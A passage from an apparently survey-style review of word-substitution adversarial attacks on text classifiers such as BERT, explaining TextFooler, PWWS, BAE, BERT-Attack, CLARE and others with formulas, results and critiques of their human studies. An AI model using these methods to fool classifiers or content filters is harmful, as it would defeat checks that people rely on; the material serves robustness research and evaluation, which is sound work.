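In the genetic attack, the language model only filters candidates. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, made fluency part of what the search tries to achieve. They gave each possible text x a score:

π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(ỹ | x)

LM(x) is the probability of the text x under a language model, and C(ỹ | x) is the victim model's probability for a wrong label ỹ. A text scores well if it is both fluent and likely to fool the model.

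To find such texts they used Metropolis-Hastings sampling, an old statistical method that wanders through possible texts and spends most of its time among those with high scores. From the current text x, it proposes a changed text x′ and accepts it with probability

α = min{ 1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / ( π(x) g(x′ | x) ) }

where g(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. Suppose that the proposal chances are equal in both directions, and that a change makes the text half as probable but raises the wrong label's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratio is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the attack accepts the change. If the wrong label's probability had stayed at 0.1, the ratio would be 0.5, and the attack would accept the change half of the time. Accepting some bad changes helps it to get out of dead ends.

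Each proposal replaces, inserts or deletes one word. For replacements and insertions, one language model scores how well each candidate word follows the text before it, another scores how well it leads into the text after it, and the attack considers the 30 best candidates. With white-box access, the attack only replaces words, and it also favours words that lie in the direction of the victim model's gradient.

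On SNLI, the black-box version fooled the model on 86.6% of the pairs, against 76.8% for the genetic attack. Its examples were also far more fluent as measured by the language model GPT-2, with an average perplexity of 359 against 834.

Human readers saw a smaller difference in fluency. Three volunteers ranked the outputs of the three attacks on 20 examples, with 1 as the most fluent. The average rank was 1.80 for the black-box version, 1.93 for the genetic attack and 2.03 for the white-box version, even though the white-box examples had the lowest perplexity. Twenty examples are too few to show whether perplexity reliably tracks human judgments of fluency, but the result is a reason not to use perplexity as a substitute for them.

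The bigger problem is that the score doesn't measure whether the changed text keeps the original's meaning. Zhang and colleagues show an entailment pair with the premise "a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth" and the hypothesis "a male has a device near his mouth". Their attack changed the hypothesis to "a man has a device near his car", and the model changed its answer from entailment to neutral. Neutral is the correct answer for the new hypothesis, so the attack was counted as a success even though the model answered correctly.

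Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended adding a similarity limit. For film reviews, they had forbidden changes to sentiment words such as "great" and to negations such as "not". Volunteers gave the correct label to 99.2% of the black-box film-review examples in a sample of 40. For SNLI, they had no such rule and asked volunteers to judge only fluency.

### Synonyms from a dictionary

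PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, takes its candidates from WordNet. The name stands for probability weighted word saliency, which is how it decides the order of replacement. For each word wᵢ in a text x with the correct label y, it first finds the synonym that most lowers the victim model's probability for y. Call the size of that drop ΔPᵢ. It then measures the word's saliency, which is the drop when the marker for an unknown word takes its place:

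Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown)

The priority of the word is

Hᵢ = ( e^Sᵢ / Σₖ e^Sₖ ) × ΔPᵢ

The fraction turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a text has three words with saliencies of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and their best synonyms lower the probability by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05. The weights are 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, so the priorities are about 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01. PWWS would replace the middle word first because, although it matters less to the prediction than the first word, its best synonym lowers the probability three times as much. PWWS then replaces the other words in order of priority until the label changes.

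On film reviews, PWWS reduced a CNN's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. When Ren and colleagues ordered the words by saliency alone, the attack replaced 14.4% of the words and reduced accuracy only to 9.6%. PWWS was much weaker on news topics, where it left two CNNs with about 56% accuracy.

PWWS has no sentence-level check. It relies on WordNet's synonyms to preserve meaning, but WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the attack doesn't check which sense the text uses. In the TextAttack library's version, the only constraints are that the attack can't change the same word twice or change function words.

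Names of people, places and organisations have no synonyms, so PWWS replaces each with the most frequent name of the same type that does not appear in training texts with the correct label. Unlike synonym substitution, this makes no attempt to keep the meaning, and it inserts a word that the model may associate with the wrong label. The same rule probably explains an example that Ren and colleagues present as a success with a single replacement. The reviewer "gave this movie 1/10", the attack changed the rating to "7", and the CNN switched from 83% negative to 90% positive. The correct label is still negative, because the rest of the review begs people not to watch the film, but it is reasonable for a model to take a rating of 7 into account.

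Six crowd workers classified the texts and rated how likely it was that a machine had modified each one, from 1 to 5. For the CNN examples, they labelled 98% of the originals and 93% of the altered reviews correctly. Their average suspicion rating rose from 1.80 for the originals to 2.50 for the altered reviews. Ren and colleagues concluded that the changes were hard to perceive, which seems too favourable given that increase.

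### Sememes and particle swarms

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, thought that word vectors give many candidate substitutes but a lot of bad ones, and that WordNet gives better candidates but has none for many words.

Zang and colleagues instead used HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. A word's sememes together are supposed to define it. Their method let one word replace another if both were the same part of speech and a sense of one had the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave 11 to 14 candidates per word, compared with three or four for the other two methods.

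Substitutes from HowNet can fit a sentence grammatically but change its meaning. One test sentence mentions a "pie dish". WordNet had no synonym for "pie", and word vectors with a language-model filter suggested "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker". HowNet produced more than 60 candidates, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "pizza". Zang and colleagues considered many of them appropriate. Two words can share all their sememes, HowNet's units of meaning, because the database describes both only as food. Replacing "pie" with "popcorn" won't change a review's sentiment, but it can change the correct answer in an entailment task.

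The search used a particle swarm, a method inspired by flocks of birds. Each of 60 "particles" is an altered version of the text. The program stores the best version each particle has reached, meaning the one with the highest score for the wrong label, and the best version any particle has reached. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and from the overall best. It is more likely to copy from its own best early on, which keeps the swarm spread out, and from the overall best later. The program also introduces new words through random replacements, which become less likely as a text moves away from the original.

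The attack by Zang and colleagues fooled BERT on 98.7% of IMDB film reviews, 91.2% of one-sentence film reviews from SST-2, and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. With a plain greedy search, success against BERT on SNLI was 42.4% when candidate substitutes came from word vectors, 52.7% when they came from WordNet, and 66.3% when they came from sememes. Replacing the greedy search with the swarm search raised the sememe figure to 78.9%. The source of candidates therefore made a larger difference in this test than the search method.

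### TextFooler

TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, selects candidate synonyms using counter-fitted word embeddings and checks that the altered sentence remains similar to the original. Jin and colleagues designed it as a simple baseline for black-box attacks.

It begins by ranking the words. Let F_Y(X) be the victim model's score for the correct label Y on the text X, and let X∖wᵢ be the text without the word wᵢ. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in the score:

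Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, the formula adds the rise in the score for Z:

Iᵢ = [ F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ) ] + [ F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X) ]

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a score of 0.9. If deleting a word lowers this score to 0.6, the word's importance is 0.3. If deleting a word lowers the score to 0.3, the prediction changes, and the rise in the other label's score is added to the drop in the correct label's score, giving an importance of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. This addition moves words that can change the label on their own towards the top of the list. TextFooler then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

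It takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each one into the text and keeps it only if the USE similarity is above a threshold. (Morris and colleagues later looked closely at this threshold.)
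4. It queries the victim model with each surviving version.
5. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one with the highest USE similarity to the original text and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label, provided that one does, and goes on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues' description of step 3 is ambiguous. In the prose, they compare the new text with the original, but in the printed algorithm, they compare it with the partly altered text from the previous step. The algorithm's version is more lenient because each replacement only has to be a small change from the last text, and small changes can add up.

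One published example starts from the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." An LSTM correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler deletes each of the twelve words in turn to rank them. Suppose that "contrived" comes first. The attack looks up its neighbours, drops those that are not the right part of speech or that lower the sentence similarity too much, and tries the rest. "Engineered" gets past these checks and lowers the LSTM's confidence, but the label stays negative, so the attack moves on. In the end "situations" has become "circumstances", "totally" has become "fully", and the LSTM labels the sentence positive:

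"The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

The attack stops as soon as the label changes. Whatever the order of the replacements, it therefore chose the first two for how much they lowered the classifier's confidence in the original label, and only the last for its similarity. A reader will still take the sentence as criticism, because the characters remain "estranged from reality". Some of the meaning is lost, though, because "contrived" criticizes the scriptwriter, while "engineered" is closer to neutral. Few critics would write "impossibly engineered circumstances". In the terms used earlier, the example is valid but its naturalness is doubtful.

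The part-of-speech check also lets some grammatical errors through. In an SNLI example, "The boys are in band uniforms" became "The boys are in band garment". Both words are nouns, but the sentence needs a plural.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked up to 1,000 texts from each of seven collections. These are the results for BERT:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Average USE similarity |
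|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.45 |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 0.57 |

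BERT was slightly more robust than the older models. On IMDB, the attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 0.3% and the CNN's to 0%. Against BERT, it used about 1,130 queries per IMDB review and 60 per SNLI pair.

The percentages of changed words mean different things for long and short texts. On IMDB, 6.1% is about 13 words in a long review. On SNLI, 18.5% is one or two words in an eight-word sentence, where each word carries more of the meaning. The similarity scores are also low for the short texts, although Jin and colleagues warn that the score is less stable below about ten words.

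Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with earlier attacks. Against an LSTM, it succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. On SNLI, TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% of the pairs, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the genetic attack had a cap on the share of changed words and only eight candidates per word instead of 50. Zang and colleagues found that PWWS did better than TextFooler in almost all of their experiments.

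The attack was much weaker without word ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, and changed the same share of words, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%.

Removing the USE check had a much smaller effect:

| Texts | After-attack accuracy with the check | Without it | USE similarity with the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 6.2% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
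| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.2% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that the check filters out irrelevant words effectively. In one of their examples, a sentence calling animated faces "very expressive" became "very affective" with the check and "very diction" without it. "Affective" is better than "diction" but still not right. Their results suggest that the check seldom constrained the attack, and on SNLI it made almost no difference to accuracy or similarity. The word vectors were mainly responsible for preserving the meaning.

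### The human study of TextFooler

Jin and colleagues had people check the results for the LSTM on MR and for BERT on SNLI. They drew 100 test sentences for each task and gave every item to two judges. According to the published version of the paper, the judges were native English speakers with a university-level education who had passed a trial batch.

The judges first rated grammar from 1 to 5, without knowing which sentences were originals. The average fell from 4.22 for originals to 4.01 for altered sentences on MR, and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. They then labeled the mixed original and altered sentences, and their labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Finally, they compared each altered sentence with its original and scored it as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

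With 100 sentences per task, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way on MR and 7 on SNLI. The study also lacks a baseline, and people don't always agree about entailment, so some of the 15% on SNLI may reflect ordinary disagreement rather than a change of meaning.

Even if the attack caused all of those disagreements, the main result would hold. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI by 85.4 points. If 15% of the altered sentences had a new correct label, and BERT's new answer was right each time, about 13 of those points would not be BERT's errors, and its accuracy would be about 17% instead of 4%. On this evidence, BERT was fragile, and it was reasonable to think most of the examples were sound. Later studies used more readers, who rated these attacks much lower.

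### What researchers believed by early 2020

By early 2020, researchers generally believed that a program could make even BERT misclassify a text by replacing a few words with synonyms, and that people would hardly notice. Each research group supported this with a human study. Several also tried retraining classifiers on the altered texts, with mixed results. The figures below show the share of texts that readers labelled correctly, except for TextFooler, where they show how often readers gave the original and altered versions the same label.

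| Attack | Study | Texts | Originals | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Kuleshov and colleagues | Yelp | 93% | 87% |
| Genetic | Alzantot and colleagues | IMDB | none shown | 92.3% |
| PWWS | Ren and colleagues | IMDB | 98% | 93% |
| Metropolis-Hastings | Zhang and colleagues | IMDB | none shown | 99.2% |
| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | MR | n/a | 92% |
| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | SNLI | n/a | 85% |
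| Genetic | Zang and colleagues | SST-2 | 90% | 74.5% |
| PWWS | Zang and colleagues | SST-2 | 90% | 66.5% |
| Sememes and swarm | Zang and colleagues | SST-2 | 90% | 72% |

Zang and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 altered sentences from each attack, and the share they labeled correctly was 15 to 24 percentage points lower than for the original sentences. (The table shows the attacks on BERT. For attacks on an LSTM, the share ranged from 65.5% to 72%.) The differences between the attacks were not statistically significant, but each attack scored significantly below the originals. Naturalness ratings were only slightly lower, averaging about 2.2 out of 3 against 2.3 for the originals.

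Length probably explains part of the gap. In a long review, the writer's opinion appears many times, so a reader can still identify the label after several bad replacements. Sentences in SST-2 average 17 words, and one bad replacement can remove the only sign of the writer's opinion. Four of the studies with high figures used long reviews. TextFooler's 92% on one-sentence reviews is an exception, though its judges were few and carefully selected.

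Zang and colleagues also showed that loosening the genetic attack's limits on vector distance and language-model score raised its success rate. Against BERT on SST-2, the rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes with the right label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives about 49 valid examples per 100 attempts before the change and 47 after it. Against the LSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from 44 to 54, although the success rate rose by more than 22 points. A higher published success rate could therefore come from a better search or from looser limits, which each group set for itself.

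## Replacements proposed by masked language models, 2020–2021

TextFooler takes its substitutes from a fixed list of neighbours for each word, so "poor" gets the same candidates whether the text is about bad service or poverty. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A word-by-word lookup may replace "poor" with "broke", which is a fair synonym elsewhere but makes no sense here, whereas "terrible" would fit. A part-of-speech check won't catch the error, because "poor" and "broke" are both adjectives.

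A masked language model such as BERT can propose replacements for any position in any text, taking the rest of the sentence into account. Three attacks from 2020 used masked language models in this way: BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who introduced BAE, believed they were the first to generate adversarial examples with a language model, but the Metropolis-Hastings attack of 2019 had already done so.

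### BAE

BAE stands for "BERT-based adversarial examples". In its replace mode, BAE-R, it works like this:

1. It ranks the words by deleting each in turn, much as TextFooler does.
2. Starting with the most important word, it hides the word behind a placeholder and has BERT predict what belongs there.
3. It keeps BERT's 50 most probable words.
4. It discards function words, words that are a different part of speech from the original, and words that bring the USE similarity below 0.8. In sentiment tasks it also discards antonyms, which it identifies with counter-fitted embeddings.
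5. It tries the remaining words on the victim model, then picks one and stops or goes on by the same rule as TextFooler.

The insert mode, BAE-I, keeps the original word and puts the placeholder to its left or right. At each word, the BAE-R/I mode either replaces or inserts, and the BAE-R+I mode does both.

BAE's similarity check is looser than its threshold of 0.8 suggests. A BAE author explained the details, most of which came from TextFooler, in emails quoted in the code for TextAttack's *BAE* recipe. BAE compares only a 15-word window around each change with the text as it stood just before that change, as TextFooler's printed algorithm does. For texts shorter than the window, the threshold drops to 0.1, which the author says accepts nearly everything. The average text is shorter than 15 words in four of the seven datasets that Garg and Ramakrishnan used.

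These are BERT's accuracies before and after each attack:

| Texts | Before | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (sentiment) | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR (sentiment) | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
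| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB texts here are single sentences, with only 100 test sentences per collection, so these figures are not comparable with results on full-length reviews.

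Replacement alone (BAE-R) lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did on every dataset except TREC, but it lowered the accuracy of an LSTM and a CNN more than TextFooler did in 13 of 14 comparisons. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BAE-R is weaker against BERT because the BERT that proposes the words and the BERT under attack share their original training, so the proposed words may not change the victim's internal representations much. Most of BAE's advantage over TextFooler on BERT came from insertion. BAE-R/I, which can either replace or insert, fooled BERT on 24.3% of the MR test sentences where BAE-R had failed, and on 12.9% where insertion alone (BAE-I) had failed, with both figures given as shares of all test sentences.

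BAE's examples read better than TextFooler's. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE-R changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". In another example, a "great" server and "perfect" service became a "decent" server and "outstanding" service. The altered sentence is still positive, but it praises the server less.

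### What BAE's readers thought

Garg and Ramakrishnan had three annotators judge examples from the attacks on BERT. For each of three datasets, the researchers mixed 100 original samples with the altered versions that fooled the model. The annotators first saw 50 other originals to learn what the data looked like, then labelled each sample's sentiment and rated its naturalness from 1 (certainly adversarial) to 5 (certainly original).

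On the first collection, naturalness averaged 4.26 for the originals, 3.91 for BAE-R, 3.71 for BAE-R+I and 3.17 for TextFooler. The annotators correctly labeled 95.7% of the originals, 85.2% of the examples from BAE-R, 83.8% from BAE-R+I and 79.1% from TextFooler. On the other two collections, the annotators' accuracy was 90.3% and 93.3% for the originals and 84.3% and 84.6% for BAE-R.

This is good evidence that BAE-R's output is more natural than TextFooler's, but the evidence for its validity is weaker. On the first collection, annotators disagreed with the supposedly correct label for about one in seven BAE-R examples, compared with one in 23 originals. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that this gap showed the limits of their attacks.

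Garg and Ramakrishnan also found that USE scores did not match the annotators' judgements. BAE-R+I had a higher average similarity than BAE-R on all seven collections, but the annotators rated its examples as less natural and labelled fewer of them correctly. Insertion keeps the original words in order, so similarity stays high even when the new word changes the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan concluded that USE is a poor measure of meaning preservation and that people need to check the examples. They had nevertheless used it to filter candidates and to claim that all the BAE attacks preserved meaning better than TextFooler. In their results, BAE-R had a lower average similarity than TextFooler in five of the seven attacks on BERT.

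### BERT-Attack

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also took candidates from BERT, but left the target word visible. If an attack hides "cat" in their example "I like the cat", BERT cannot recover the original word from the rest of the sentence, and "dog" fits just as well. They therefore gave BERT the complete sentence and took its most probable words at each position, hoping that the visible word would keep the suggestions close to its own meaning. This also needs less computation, because a single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position, while hiding the words one by one takes a pass for each.

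According to the original papers and the code of TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, BAE masks the word to be replaced before the model proposes substitutes, while BERT-Attack leaves it visible. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reverses these descriptions. BERT-Attack does mask words at an earlier stage, when it ranks them by importance.

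The attack then goes through the words in ranked order and considers up to 48 replacements for each, according to an author's emails quoted in TextAttack's code. For most datasets, it may change at most 40% of the words in a text, a limit the author calls trivial because most attacks need only a few changes.

BERT's vocabulary stores rare words as pieces, so BERT-Attack combines candidates for each piece. With 48 candidates per piece, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. The attack ranks the combinations by perplexity and keeps the best ones as candidate words. On Yelp, handling these words reduced BERT's after-attack accuracy from 7.1% to 5.1%. Li, Ma and colleagues measured 16 seconds per IMDB review for their attack and 42 for TextFooler, but TextAttack includes a warning that its own version of BERT-Attack is very slow.

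BERT-Attack has few constraints. It filters out function words and, for sentiment tasks only, antonyms. It has no part-of-speech check and no similarity check during the search. Li, Ma and colleagues instead applied USE to finished examples and discarded those that scored too low. One of them said by email that the minimum was between 0.4 and 0.7 for collections like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for collections like MultiNLI. A minimum of 0.2 rejects very little. TextAttack uses 0.2 for all texts and applies it during the search, so its users run a somewhat different attack from the original.

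These are the results against BERT. For the two entailment collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, the attacks changed the hypothesis:

| Texts | After-attack accuracy, TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Queries, TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1,134 | 454 |
| Yelp | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 4.1% | 743 | 273 |
| AG's News | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 357 | 213 |
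| Fake news | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 4,403 | 1,558 |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% | 12.4% | 60 | 16 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 78 | 19 |

BERT-Attack was only slightly more damaging than TextFooler, and less so on SNLI, but it changed fewer words and used far fewer queries everywhere.

In the human study, three annotators judged 100 original and 100 altered texts each from IMDB and MultiNLI. Their majority-vote accuracy fell from 91% on the originals to 85% on the altered texts for IMDB, and from 90% to 70% for MultiNLI. Grammar ratings, out of 5, fell by 0.2 points on IMDB and 0.4 on MultiNLI.

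Li, Ma and colleagues explain the larger drop by noting that a premise and its hypothesis share many words, so changing one of them makes the relation hard for people to judge. This implies that the correct label may have changed. They also switched off the antonym filter for entailment, where an antonym does at least as much harm as in a review. In one published example, the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", while the hypothesis claimed that all of them do. The correct label was contradiction, but BERT's prediction changed to neutral. Replacing "some" with "many" changes the premise's meaning, although a reader who saw a contradiction before will probably still see one.

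Li, Ma and colleagues also tested whether more candidates per word would harm the meaning. USE similarity fell by less than 2%, and they inferred that all the candidates were reasonable. This doesn't follow if USE is a poor measure of meaning, as Garg and Ramakrishnan had found. Elsewhere, Li, Ma and colleagues wrote more cautiously that BERT's suggestions are sometimes antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

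### CLARE

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, hides the target text in all of its operations. It uses a smaller version of RoBERTa, another masked language model, and has three ways to change a text:

- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, as when "fantastic" becomes "amazing".
- Insert adds a gap between two words and fills it, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
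- Merge hides two neighbouring words behind one placeholder, as when "New York" becomes "York". CLARE merges only within noun phrases, which helps to keep the grammar intact.

Write x for the original text, x̃ for the text with the gap, and x̃_z for the text with the word z in the gap. The candidates for the gap are

Z = { z : p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }

where p is the probability under the masked language model, sim is the USE similarity in a window around the change, and k and ℓ are thresholds. From Z, CLARE takes the word that leaves the victim model with the lowest probability for the correct label.

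CLARE finds the best change for each position in the original text before applying any of them, then applies them one at a time, starting with the most damaging, until the label flips. BAE and BERT-Attack instead choose positions by measuring the effect of removing or hiding the existing word, but a word can matter a great deal to the classifier and have no useful substitute. When Li, Zhang and colleagues restricted CLARE to replacements, it still succeeded more often than BERT-Attack on AG's News, 66.7% against 63.4%.

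They compared the attacks on 1,000 news items of at most 100 words. The last four columns are averages over the successful examples:

| Attack on BERT | Attack success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 145 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
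| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The original texts had an average perplexity of 63. CLARE scored best on every measure. TextFooler's success rate fell by more than half when GPT-2 filtered out substitutes that did not fit the context, which means many of its successes had depended on such words.

The success rates that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured are well below those in the attacks' own papers. For the same collection, the accuracies that Jin and colleagues reported imply a success rate of about 87% for TextFooler, and those that Li, Ma and colleagues reported imply about 89% for BERT-Attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the punctuation in the texts because they had found that a classifier trained without it is easier to fool. They also applied the same similarity check to every attack.

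An ablation removed CLARE's two constraints, the similarity threshold and the language model, one at a time. Without the similarity threshold, the success rate rose only from 79.1% to 82.4%, and the average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Without the language model, CLARE drew 200 random tokens for each gap and kept those that passed the similarity check. The success rate rose to 95.7%, the perplexity nearly doubled, and the similarity fell to 0.61. The similarity check alone therefore offers little protection against random replacements, since enough of them passed for nearly all the attacks to succeed.

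### CLARE's human study

Li, Zhang and colleagues asked judges to compare the CLARE and TextFooler versions of 300 news items on which both attacks had succeeded, and collected five responses to each question about each pair. The judges found CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56.1% of responses and TextFooler's in 15.8%, with no preference in the rest. On fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's version in 42.5% of responses and TextFooler's in 8.9%.

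The judges assigned the correct topic to 68.0% of the items altered by CLARE, 70.1% of those altered by TextFooler and 71% of the originals. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to overlapping categories, such as business and technology. Because the judges often disagreed with the correct labels even on unaltered news, the test could have missed some changes of label. Still, it shows that CLARE's texts, though more fluent, did not keep the correct label more often than TextFooler's.

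The judges had instructions to ignore differences in names and numbers when comparing meanings, which excused quite serious changes. In one baseball report, CLARE moved the game from Los Angeles to Milwaukee, and TextFooler turned "San Diego Padres" into "Tome José Dodger". Nouns accounted for 64% of CLARE's replacements in this collection, and readers often rely on names to identify a news item's topic.

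Other published examples are fluent but change the meaning. A restaurant review reported that the server was new "but that did not impact our service at all", and CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance". The review is still positive, but its writer no longer makes the same point. In an entailment example, a woman snaps her fingers and says a magic word, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "but nothing unexpected happened". The hypothesis was that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work, and the victim model changed its answer from neutral to contradiction. The new answer is defensible, because if nothing unexpected happened, the spell may have worked.

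### Fitting the context and keeping the meaning

When an attack masks a word, the model's suggestions depend only on the words that remain. BERT therefore produces the same list for "the food was good" and "the food was bad", since both become "the food was ___". Garg and Ramakrishnan used the first sentence to warn that BERT may replace "good" with "bad", and they added the USE filter for this reason. BAE-R and CLARE's replacements rely only on filters to preserve the meaning of the original word.

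BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, which gives BERT some information about it but does not require BERT to suggest synonyms. Chiang and Lee later found that fewer than one in 30 of BERT's suggestions were true synonyms, whether the word was masked or visible, and independent readers gave these attacks poor ratings. *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from film reviews. BERT-Attack changed a film that "rivals the top japanese animations" into one that rivals "the bottom" ones, which reverses the praise. BAE changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the finances are immaculate", which is grammatical and still positive but no longer about acting.

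The antonym filters in BAE and BERT-Attack were meant to catch replacements that reverse a word's meaning. Both filters rely on counter-fitted embeddings, which are context-free word vectors, because BERT could not distinguish antonyms from synonyms. TextAttack's versions of the two attacks omit this filter, so "bad" can replace "good" whenever the result passes the similarity check.

The problem was known before anyone built these attacks. Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, used a language model to make extra training sentences for classifiers by swapping words. For "the actors are fantastic", the model often gave high probabilities to "bad" and "terrible", which would have put a negative sentence into the training data with a positive label. Kobayashi's solution was to give the model the label y as well as the context:

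p(w | y, context) in place of p(w | context)

The suggestions for "fantastic" included "funny", "honest" and "entertaining" when the label was positive, and "tired", "forgettable" and "dull" when it was negative. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) applied the same label conditioning to BERT.

Kobayashi's method preserves the label but not the rest of the meaning. Kobayashi accepted "movies" or "songs" as replacements for "actors" because a training sentence only has to be natural and correctly labelled. None of the three attacks of 2020 adopted the method, although it would have suited attacks on sentiment classifiers, where keeping the label is often enough.

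Researchers are still working around the problem. In *HQA-VLAttack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attack models that match images with captions. They point out that a masked language model may fill "I ___ you" with either "love" or "hate", so they take substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings and use BERT-Attack's method only for words missing from those embeddings. *PivotAttack* (2026), an attack on text classifiers, also uses counter-fitted embeddings, on the grounds that they handle synonyms and antonyms better. It then picks the candidate that keeps the sentence's embedding closest to that of the original. TextFooler used the same source of candidates, which ignores context and so gives the same substitutes for "poor" whether the word describes a waiter's service or his bank balance.

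## The 2020 re-evaluation with stricter constraints

In 2020, Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until readers agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning, and most of the attacks that had succeeded then failed. Two other groups had already tried to measure how attacks change a text.

### Two precursors

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, studied attacks on machine translation. Translation has no correct label for an attack to preserve, so they required an adversarial example to keep the meaning of the source sentence while destroying the meaning of its translation. Without the first requirement, they pointed out, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would be acceptable.

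They turned the rule into a score. Let x be the source sentence and x̂ its altered version, y a human translation of x, and y_M and ŷ_M the model's translations of x and x̂. With a similarity measure s that runs from 0 to 1,

d = ( s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M) ) / s(y, y_M)

success = s(x, x̂) + d

Here d is the share of the translation's quality that the attack destroys, or 0 if the translation gets no worse. Suppose the altered sentence has a similarity of 0.85 to the original, and the translation's similarity to the human translation falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Then d is 0.25 and the score is 1.10. A score above 1 means the attack damaged the translation more than the source.

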